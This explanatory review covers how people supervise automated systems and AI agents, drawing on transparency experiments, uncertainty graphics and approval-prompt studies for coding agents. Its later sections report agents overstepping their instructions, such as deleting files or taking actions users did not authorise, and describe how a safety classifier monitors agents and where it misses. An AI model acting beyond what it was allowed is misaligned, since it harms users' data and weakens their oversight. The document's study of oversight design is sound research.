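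Even a less obvious forecast may not improve decisions. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bass and others in which people judged air traffic with the help of automation. Participants did better when the screen showed how uncertain conditions were, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### More detail, less checking

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transparency helps as much when an agent is often wrong as when it is rarely wrong. In each of 120 missions, 193 participants had up to a minute to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. A decision aid called the Recommender scored both vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and recommended one. It worked correctly in either 65% or 90%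 of the missions. In the others, it overlooked a hazard such as a thunderstorm or miscalculated its effect, and sometimes recommended the wrong vehicle as a result.

All participants saw the Recommender's final scores. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each had raised or lowered a score. Gegoff and colleagues broadly equate this fuller screen with level 3, because it includes the projected effect of each hazard. But the extra information mostly showed how the scores were calculated, so the experiment comes closer to comparing a long explanation with a short one.

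The long explanation worked well in most respects. When the advice was good, people both accepted it and correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate in 94% of cases, up from 88%. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average, down from 18.0, and rated workload fell from 57.6 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale. With the shorter explanation, people turned down or misjudged more good advice when the Recommender was unreliable than when it was reliable, but the longer explanation removed this difference.

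The long explanation did not help people catch bad advice from the more reliable Recommender. They rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations when they saw the short explanation and 65% when they saw the long one. People who saw the long explanation with the less reliable Recommender rejected 76%. Those who saw it with the more reliable Recommender also decided the fastest. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that these participants were checking less carefully, but they did not track where people looked. Each participant with the more reliable Recommender saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so their rejection rates are based on few decisions per person.

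Airline pilots behaved similarly in an experiment covered by van de Merwe and colleagues. The pilots acted as ground operators who had to divert aircraft when the planned airport was unavailable, and a planning system recommended where to land. The more transparent the system was, the less the pilots verified its plans. Less checking saves time if the screen already shows what they would have looked up, but it is dangerous if the screen is wrong.

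Adding accurate information can also do harm. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) summarises the convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues, in which short reasons made people less likely to follow bad advice but superfluous information hurt performance. The superfluous information, the age of each report, was accurate and only a few words long, but Wright and colleagues thought it made the situation more ambiguous. A level 3 panel usually adds much more information. If its forecast helps people but its length or ambiguity hinders them, an experiment may find no effect, even though a shorter version of the forecast would have been useful.

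### Six displays, one at a time

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) tested the levels separately rather than cumulatively. In an online game, 180 people defended cities by shooting down missiles, 30% of which were not heading for a city. In some sessions an agent controlled the aim, and players could take over the crosshair at any time. The agent was wrong in 20% of its decisions.

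Each group of 30 people saw one of six displays, two for each SAT level. At each level, one display was descriptive (it informed the person's own decision) and the other was prescriptive (it steered the person towards a particular choice). The table compares people's performance with a display to their performance without any help. They did the aiming themselves in both kinds of session.

| Display | Level and type | What it showed | Change in share of threatening missiles hit | Change in share of hits that were threats |
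|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | 1, prescriptive | Which missiles the agent took for threats | −1 point | −1 point |
| Priority numbers | 1, descriptive | The order in which the agent ranked them | +4 | +5 |
| Threat prioritisation | 2, prescriptive | Larger, more opaque squares on more urgent threats | +7 | +1 |
| Missile paths | 2, descriptive | Where each missile was heading | +3 | +5 |
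| Agent plan | 3, prescriptive | Lines joining the agent's targets in order | −9 | −1 |
| Performance graph | 3, descriptive | Whether results were getting better or worse | 0 | +2 |

Daronnat and colleagues concluded that level 1 improved performance most and that level 3 brought no clear improvement. But the levels are a poor guide to which displays are forecasts. The missile paths count as level 2 even though they forecast where the missiles will land, while the performance graph counts as level 3 even though it mainly shows how well people have been doing. If we compare the displays by content instead, a forecast of the missiles was associated with somewhat better shooting, and a forecast of the agent's next targets with clearly worse shooting.

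Of the six, the agent plan is the closest to a forecast of what an agent will do, so its poor result matters. But the agent did not aim in these sessions. People did the shooting themselves, and the lines showed the order in which the agent would have fired, so they amounted to instructions to follow or ignore. When the agent did aim, people scored higher whichever display they had.

Those sessions are closer to supervision. People who saw the agent's plan, which showed its next targets, spent significantly less time in control of the crosshair than people who saw threat shapes, threat prioritisation or missile paths. They also trusted the agent more than the group with threat shapes did. (The paper's discussion reverses this trust result.) Less time in control would be good if people still took over when the agent chose a wrong target, but Daronnat and colleagues don't report whether this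 happened.

A display of an agent's decision space, the set of options it chooses from, comes even closer to showing a range of next actions. Its designers wanted operators to know what to expect from a system that recommends decisions, so that they would stay alert and override it when it was wrong. In a simulated command-and-control task, people performed better with this display than with a static alternative, but only in certain scenarios. Both displays represented the decision, so the test mainly compared two ways of drawing it and doesn't show how people would have performed without seeing the options.

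### Seventeen experiments together

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched the literature from 2000 to the start of 2021 and found 17 studies in safety-critical fields that compared degrees of transparency. They judged transparency favourably overall, but their verdict depended on what people had to do.

In six of the studies, people responded to proposals. Three found that more transparency led people to accept and reject proposals correctly more often, and a fourth found no effect. One of the later studies, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), resembled the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. People chose between two plans for a search by uncrewed vehicles, and they decided more accurately with more transparency. None of the six studies found a change in workload. Response times fell in two, rose in one and stayed the same in another.

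In five studies, people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance in these studies too, usually without adding workload. In the remaining six studies, people only watched, and the results were unclear.

The review gives no average effect because the papers reported their statistics too differently to be combined. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts. Gegoff and colleagues, in a 2023 summary of the research, also found that transparency typically helps, but in some work it had no benefit or made people more inclined to agree with the automation. In a study that reports only correct acceptances, this greater inclination to agree would look like an improvement.

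The studies of supervision are the most relevant to someone watching an AI agent. In two of them, by a different Chen with Campbell, Gonzalez and Coppin, people monitored uncrewed aircraft and steered them away from hazards by hand. When people had more information about what the aircraft were doing and could do, including their past, present or projected flight paths, they had better awareness and less workload. There was also some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner. A forecast should bring this kind of benefit, but the aircraft could also exchange messages with the operator in plain language, so the projected path may account for only part of it.

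Results were more mixed for nuclear power plant crews. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in full simulators. In the first two, screens showed what the automation was doing at individual components, and van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews responded faster and felt less workload. In the third, an agent ran procedures across the whole plant, and separate screens showed its past, current and upcoming actions. The screens brought no clear benefit, and crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have been able to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew their attention.

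This last experiment may be the most similar of these to supervising an AI agent through a panel that lists its plan. Its results are a reason to be careful about where to put such a panel, though they can't show whether the upcoming actions, the history or the separate screens caused the trouble.

### What stacked levels can't show

All 17 studies in the review added information cumulatively, so a screen with forecasts also had everything on the simpler screens. This design can show whether a forecast is worth adding to reasons, but not whether it could replace them, which matters when the supervisor has time to read only one.

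Suppose that supervisors reject 50% of an agent's wrong proposals when they see only the proposal, 65% when they also see reasons, 70% when they see a forecast instead of reasons, and 72% when they see both. A stacked experiment that added reasons first and then the forecast would measure only the 50%, 65% and 72%. Reasons would appear to add 15 points and the forecast 7, even though the forecast is more useful on its own. If the experiment had added the forecast first, the forecast would appear to add 20 points and reasons 2.

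An experiment with all four screens, including the missing combination of levels 1 and 3 that Chen and colleagues recommended for urgent decisions, would settle this. A fifth screen, with irrelevant text as long as the forecast, would show how much the extra reading alone hurts performance.

Researchers would also have to agree on what a forecast is. Chen and colleagues describe a display that shows how much fuel a plan would use and turns red if the vehicle would fall below its refuelling line. They list this under level 2, as a constraint on the agent's choice, although it looks like a projected outcome. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that experimenters differed over what belonged at each level, and that this may explain some of their conflicting results.

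### From advice to an agent's own actions

In most of the experiments with proposals, the agent waited for an answer. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, acknowledge this limit in the army's research on the SAT model, where each trial was "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on the trials before it. People did not have to notice for themselves that something was going wrong, and their choices did not change what the agent did next. They usually also had a second plan in front of them, so they could reject a bad proposal without having to think of a better one.

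These results therefore apply best to approval prompts, where an AI agent also stops and waits. For the backup folder, level 1 would show the delete command, level 2 would show that the folder is large and unused, and level 3 would show the consequences of deleting it. A developer who read at level 3 that the only copy of the customer records would disappear would hardly need the other two levels.

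But the agent can include this warning only if it has found the records in the folder. If it has missed them, its recommendation and forecast will be wrong but consistent with each other. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people could catch such omissions because a separate map showed every hazard, including those the Recommender had missed. A developer needs a similar independent source, such as a list of the folder's contents or a check for other copies.

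A forecast of the agent's next action may make matters worse when the agent does not wait. Barnes and colleagues argue that a display in a self-driving car that suggests an immediate action could lead the driver to intervene when they shouldn't, or to take over too slowly to prevent an accident. They would rather have the display show traffic and pedestrians further ahead and leave emergency braking to the car. They did not test this, but it fits older experiments with predictor displays, in which the best look-ahead depended on how quickly the system responded.

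## Drawing uncertain forecasts so that people decide well

The supply truck's screen showed its chances of arriving on time as numbers. A designer could also draw them as bars, a shaded region or a set of possible journeys. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human-Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) collects such techniques for screens built on the SAT model, including its level 3. Much of the evidence on how the format affects decisions comes instead from forecasts of hurricanes and bus arrivals, and from tools that write computer code.

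### How forecasters build the hurricane cone

When a hurricane threatens the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that starts at the storm and widens along its expected path. Forecasters predict where the centre of the storm will be at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead, then draw a circle around each position and join the circles to form the cone. According to *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors for that length of time over the past five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles at 12 hours, 95 at three days and 200 (about 370 kilometres) at five days.

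The width of the cone therefore depends on past forecast errors, not on the storm's size or how erratic it is. The Atlantic cone is about 4–8% smaller in 2026 than in 2025, as the National Hurricane Center announced before the season, because the sample of past errors changed.

About a third of the time, the centre of the storm will be outside the circle for that hour. Even so, Robbie Berg of the hurricane center said that people were surprised when a storm left the cone, according to an article on Skeptical Science. In the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center also issued a second cone, described in its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*. It uses ellipses instead of circles to separate errors in the storm's speed from errors in its direction, and the center expects the storm to stay within each ellipse 90% of the time. This should surprise fewer people, though a storm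 can still cross the new cone's edge.

### Mistaking uncertainty for size, and an edge for a limit

Many people think a widening cone means a growing storm. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, showed students either a cone or a set of lines, each a possible track of the storm. Some of the students were also shown the storm's current diameter and asked to estimate its diameter when it reached an oil rig. Neither display showed the storm's future size, yet students who saw the cone gave larger estimates. Afterwards, 70% of all those who had seen a cone agreed that it showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who had seen tracks. The widening actually means that forecasters become less certain over time, but only 39% of the cone group agreed that the display showed this,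 compared with 53% of the track group.

Padilla and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ruginski and others, in which people estimated the damage to oil rigs. People expected more damage at the centre of the path later in the forecast than earlier when they saw any of three versions of the cone, but less when they saw separate tracks.

People also treat the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger. Witt, Clegg and colleagues, in *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, asked 40 students to decide whether to evacuate a town 12 hours before a hurricane might hit it. Students saw either a cone or an animation in which 18 small squares moved across the map along possible paths. The instructions said that the cone contained 67% of the predicted paths, so a town just outside it was still in danger. With the cone, students nevertheless evacuated towns just outside the edge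 much less often than towns just inside it. This difference was about 18 percentage points larger with the cone than with the animation, which had no edge.

Students who saw the cone evacuated 94% of towns at the centre of the predicted path, while those who saw the animation evacuated 72%. It's hard to say which group decided better, because the instructions described the losses from each kind of mistake without giving figures. The animation also played only once, for about 150 milliseconds, while the cone stayed on the screen until the student answered.

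If a screen lists actions that cover 95% of what an agent might do, supervisors may treat the other 5% as impossible, even if the screen shows the 95% figure.

### What changes with single tracks

Drawing separate tracks removes the edge and shows where the possible paths cluster. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* reports that people estimated probabilities with the smallest overall bias when they saw plots of individual predictions, and made large overestimates when they saw plots that summarised the predictions.

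However, tracks can mislead people about particular places. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students pairs of oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The better answer was always the inner rig, the one nearer the middle of the forecast, because the storm was more likely to pass there. Students chose the outer rig in 304 of 688 trials when a track crossed it, but in only 12 of 688 when a track crossed the inner rig. The tracks are only a sample of the possible paths, so whether one touches a rig or just misses it means very little. The bias remained when 35 other students repeated the experiment with the option of answering that the damage would be equal.

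Supervisors could make the same mistake if a screen shows a few sample runs of an agent. If one run deletes the folder "old_backup", the developer may protect that folder and overlook a similar one that no sample run touched.

### Twenty dots and a moving picture

A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes that people can count. To make one with 20 dots, a designer divides the forecast into 20 slices that each have a 5% chance, takes the middle value of each slice, and puts a dot at that value on a scale. Dots at the same value form a stack.

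Suppose an app forecasts a bus's arrival with 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. One dot is at 6 minutes from now, one at 7, two at 8, three at 9, four at 10, three at 11 and two at 12, with single dots at 13, 14, 16 and 19. A rider who accepts a 10% chance of missing the bus can count two dots from the left, at 6 and 7 minutes, and plan to reach the stop by minute 8. *Quantile Dot Plot Example* gives the same rule for a rider who is willing to miss two buses out of 20. The rider can also see that four dots are later than 12 minutes, so there is a 20% chance that the bus will arrive after that.

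A hypothetical outcome plot shows possible outcomes one after another instead of side by side. The computer draws each outcome at random from the forecast and shows it for a fraction of a second. In one frame the bus comes at 9 minutes, in the next at 14, then at 10. People judge how likely something is from how often they see it. A 2015 paper by Hullman, Resnick and Adar, which Fernandes and colleagues cite in the bus experiment described next, reports that these plots work better than error bars and violin plots for judging how reliably one quantity exceeds another. The racing squares in the hurricane experiment were similar, except that all 18 outcomes appeared almost at once.

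### Decisions about catching a bus

People can read a probability correctly and still make a bad decision with it. An earlier study of bus forecasts found that people's probability estimates varied less with dotplots than with other displays, but it didn't test their decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) therefore asked 408 people online to choose when to go to the bus stop.

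Each person saw one of ten displays and made as many as 40 decisions. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute at home and 14 for every minute at brunch, and lost 14 for every minute waiting at the bus stop. The coins became bonus pay. After every decision, people learned when the bus had come and what they had earned.

Because a rider can choose badly and still be lucky, Fernandes and colleagues calculated what each choice would have earned on average over all the times the bus might have come, and divided this by the average for the best possible choice. People with 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best possible average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw plots of the chance that the bus had not yet come did nearly as well.

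How well people decided using short statements depended on the probability stated. One display gave a time and an 85% chance that the bus would arrive then or later. People who saw it did poorly and hardly improved with practice, but those who saw statements with 60% or 99% did almost as well as those who saw 20-dot plots. Fernandes and colleagues think the wording was too rigid, since a single probability can't suit both an important meeting and a casual lunch. They also suspect that people read 85% and 99% as nearly the same.

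An agent's screen that says only "95% likely to be safe" would have the same problem. The supervisor in the earlier cleanup example should intervene whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%, so they would have to stop the agent every time they saw that message. The message may be the right summary for someone with less at stake.

The experiment is good evidence that a better drawing can improve people's decisions as well as their reading of the forecast. But the riders had two advantages that a supervisor will seldom have. They faced the same kind of choice dozens of times with immediate feedback, and their forecasts were correct because the computer sampled each arrival time from the distribution on the screen.

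### Highlighting doubtful code

Programmers who accept code from a language model are doing something closer to supervision, because they have to find the few bad parts and leave the rest alone. Models write code in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assign a probability to each one. A tool can highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability, but these are often harmless. For example, a new variable could have many good names, so each name has a low probability. Highlighting can also miss a common mistake, because the model may give it a high probability.

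*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting improbable tokens with highlighting the tokens that programmers would probably edit. The researchers took flawed answers that OpenAI's 2022 model Codex had given to three short exercises. Nine programmers first corrected the answers, with six working on each exercise, and the researchers counted a token as a likely edit if at least four of the six had changed it. Then 30 other programmers each did the three exercises, one with no highlights, one with the improbable tokens highlighted and one with the likely edits highlighted. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text.

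| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting improbable tokens had no benefit. Programmers were significantly faster when the tool highlighted tokens likely to be edited than when it highlighted improbable ones, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Programmers left 54% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged without highlighting and 35% with it. For improbable tokens, highlighting made almost no difference (77% unchanged without it and 74% with it).

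This was a favourable test for the likely edits, because the tool had learned them from people who had already corrected the same code. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to predict likely edits for new code. They collected programs that failed their tests, had stronger models repair them with as few changes as possible, and trained predictors on which lines had changed. The best predictors had a Brier skill score of about 0.2 for lines, meaning that the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened was about 20% smaller than if they had given every line the same average probability. Such predictions are useful but far from certain, and Gros and Devanbu did not test whether they helped programmers. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also describes finding the faulty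 lines as substantially harder than judging whether a whole answer is correct.

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea in a way that is more relevant to agents. Its assistant also starts from the model's uncertainty, but a second model rates how much each alternative would change the program's behaviour, including its security. The tool then highlights only the places where the model was uncertain and the choice matters. Programmers can open a highlight to see the alternatives, each with a short explanation.

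Eighteen participants used both HiLDe and an ordinary assistant that offered up to five complete versions of the code. They left 31% fewer security vulnerabilities with HiLDe, an average of 2.67 instead of 3.89. They took about 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe instead of 36, although they did not report a higher mental load. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the highlights, because HiLDe also added the alternatives and explanations.

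When using the ordinary assistant, five participants assumed a pattern was correct because it appeared in several versions. One thought it was "standard procedure". A supervisor who sees that an agent would do the same thing in 70 of 100 runs could make the same mistake, since the figure measures how consistent the agent is, not whether it is right.

People also need to know what a highlight means. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a code review tool that highlighted the parts of a change that most influenced a model's estimate of its risk. Of 55 pieces of feedback, 48 were negative. One problem was that a highlighted line might have lowered the estimate instead of raising it. The feedback came only from people who chose to send it, so it doesn't show how common the problems were, but the same ambiguity would be just as confusing in a display of an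 agent's possible actions.

### One set of actions in three layouts

An agent's possible next actions are separate categories with no natural order, so a display can't show them as a cone or an interval, and supervisors can't count outcomes from the left. They can still count how often each action occurs, but the most important action may be the rarest.

In a variation of the cleanup example, the developer has told the agent to avoid deleting old files. At the backup folder, the agent has a 70% chance of compressing it, 17% of asking the developer, 10% of leaving it alone and 3% of deleting it anyway. (How to obtain such probabilities is a separate problem.) The loss from deletion is 100, as before. Compression has a loss of 0.5 because it slows the server for a while. Asking has a loss of 1 because it takes the developer's time, and leaving the folder alone has a loss of 2 because someone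 will have to find space elsewhere.

| Position | By probability | By probability × harm | Out of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compress: 70% | Delete: 3.00 | Compress: 70 |
| 2 | Ask: 17% | Compress: 0.35 | Ask: 17 |
| 3 | Leave alone: 10% | Leave alone: 0.20 | Leave alone: 10 |
| 4 | Delete: 3% | Ask: 0.17 | Delete: 3 |

Ranking by probability suits a developer who wants to know what the agent will do next, but it puts the deletion last, where a busy reader may not look. A list of the three most likely actions would leave it out. Yet at 3%, the deletion alone justifies an intervention that carries a loss of 2. Ranking by probability has the same weakness as highlighting improbable tokens, because the agent's probabilities don't indicate which actions a person needs to check.

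Ranking actions by probability times harm puts the deletion first. The closest method researchers have tested with users is HiLDe's highlighting, which combines uncertainty with importance. But if the agent has missed the customer records and rates the harm of deletion at 1 instead of 100, the product falls from 3.00 to 0.03 and the deletion drops to the bottom of the list. The product also hides the difference between a 3% chance of losing 100 and a 30% chance of losing 10. And the developer may learn to ignore the warning, because the agent will delete nothing in about 97 of every 100 similar situations where it appears.

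Frequencies out of 100 let people count outcomes, as dotplots do, and make it easier to imagine the three runs in which the records disappear. But the number of runs has to be large enough. Twenty dots can show a 3% chance only as no dots or as one dot, which would mean 5%. Animations have a similar problem. If one shows 50 random outcomes, there is about a 22% chance (0.97 to the power of 50) that the deletion never appears. For a disaster with a chance of one in 1,000, even 100 runs are too few. If the designer sorts the outcomes by frequency, the deletion is still at the bottom.

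The best display would probably order the actions by probability times harm but print the frequency and the consequence separately, as in "Delete the folder: 3 of 100 runs. Destroys the only copy of the customer records." This draws attention to the deletion and lets the developer disagree with the estimate of harm. A last line for "something else" would remind people that the agent could take an action not on the list, though the hurricane experiment suggests that a reminder in words may not be enough.

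A test of these layouts could use the bus experiment's scoring method, setting a fixed loss for each kind of error and comparing supervisors' choices with the best possible ones. Most of the situations should be harmless, as they are in real supervision. But this would give supervisors less to learn from than the riders with dotplots, who improved with practice because they learned from every decision. A supervisor who faces a 3% risk will see the agent delete the folder about once in 33 times, and may have to make the right choice without having seen it happen before.

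## Approving one action at a time in coding agents

A coding agent's approval prompt avoids most of these layout problems because it shows only the pending action. Developers may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, so their responses are good evidence of how people treat a forecast once it becomes routine.

### What the user sees and decides

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can choose Manual mode, in which the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the actions that don't need approval, such as reading files in the agent's working folders. The user can allow an action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. Manual was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions on most plans in "auto mode",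 where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

A prompt for a file edit may preview the changed lines. For shell commands, most products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some commands reveal very little about what they will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example and counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports about agents working with files.

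The user therefore has to work out what the command will do and whether it fits the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). Focusing on these requests is a sensible way to save effort, as long as users can recognize a dangerous command without reading it closely.

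Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Code review can't make up for this, because a deleted folder may leave no trace in the code. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

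### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how many harmful actions these habits let through, which surveys can't show. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but approval never ran anything dangerous.

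Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The unsafe approval rate was therefore about 86% for people and 11% for the classifier. Anthropic also counted the commands that only the testers or only the classifier blocked, and the rest of this table is calculated from those counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
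|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would still have had to answer every prompt. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11%.

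Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random, so the testers who got past 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

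The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose customer records are at stake might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures how often a large group missed such commands, not how reliable any one person is. Anthropic ran the experiment while preparing to make auto mode the default, so a replication by someone else would be valuable.

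The published results also omit how many safe commands the testers refused, so d' cannot be calculated and the cause of the decline is unclear. If testers refused 3% of safe commands early in a session and 0.5% late in it, their d' would be about 0.93 both times. They would have become more permissive but no worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and designers would need to make people more willing to refuse. If testers refused 3% throughout, their d' would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24, and designers would need to help people recognize dangerous commands.

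The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's justifications, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but still let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A careful user, who knows what they meant to allow, could catch many of these mistakes. Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

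Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake can do more damage.

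### Why people refuse plans more often

Users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. If so, a longer forecast might hold a supervisor's attention better than a single command.

But a rejection rate doesn't measure scrutiny. Even a perfectly attentive user would refuse few commands and many plans if nearly all the commands were fine and many of the plans were not. Commands that carry out an approved plan have already passed one review, so they should contain fewer surprises. Refusing a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started carrying it out.

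People also refuse plans for reasons unrelated to harm. A plan can be too ambitious, solve the wrong problem, or use a design the developer dislikes. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The first three problems are easy to see in a plan, but vague wording can still hide a risky command. To learn whether people catch more harm in plans, researchers have to plant harmful steps in them, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts.

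### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue builds because nearly every action turns out to be harmless, so users see less and less reason to read the prompts. A third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of a fast assistant.

Many users respond by getting rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some time bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. This is understandable given how much there is to review. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and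 colleagues, 2026).

Participants in the formative study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that failures could "snap" them back into checking, and that they often decided whether to look further based on whether the program visibly worked. That test won't reveal that an agent has deleted the only copy of some records if the program keeps running.

Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action individually. Another set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but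 the group that used them blocked a smaller share of the seven excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they decided little in advance. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 at the prompt. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people with fewer prompts approved more.

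### Choosing when to ask

Designers can also choose when an agent asks for approval. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. People usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then corrected the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there.

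Suppose an agent carries out eight steps, each of which takes 20 seconds to redo. The user needs 10 seconds to check a result and 2 seconds to inspect each step when looking for a mistake. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the user spends 10 seconds checking and 4 finding the mistake, the agent redoes seven steps in 140 seconds, and a final check takes 10, for a total of 164 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, and the total falls to 94 seconds even though the user checks three times. But if the mistake is at step 7, the extra check saves no repeated work, and the total rises from 74 to 76 seconds.

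Nobody knows beforehand where the mistake will be, so the model weighs each possibility by its probability. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to check the result at step j, D the time to inspect the steps up to the mistake, F the time to tell the agent how to fix it, and R the time to redo steps m to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k. The program starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the next check that makes T smallest from each earlier point. Unreliable steps and steps that are slow to redo make earlier checks more worthwhile.

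Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Tasks took about 29% less time when the mistake came early and 2% less when it came in the middle, but 4.5% more when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

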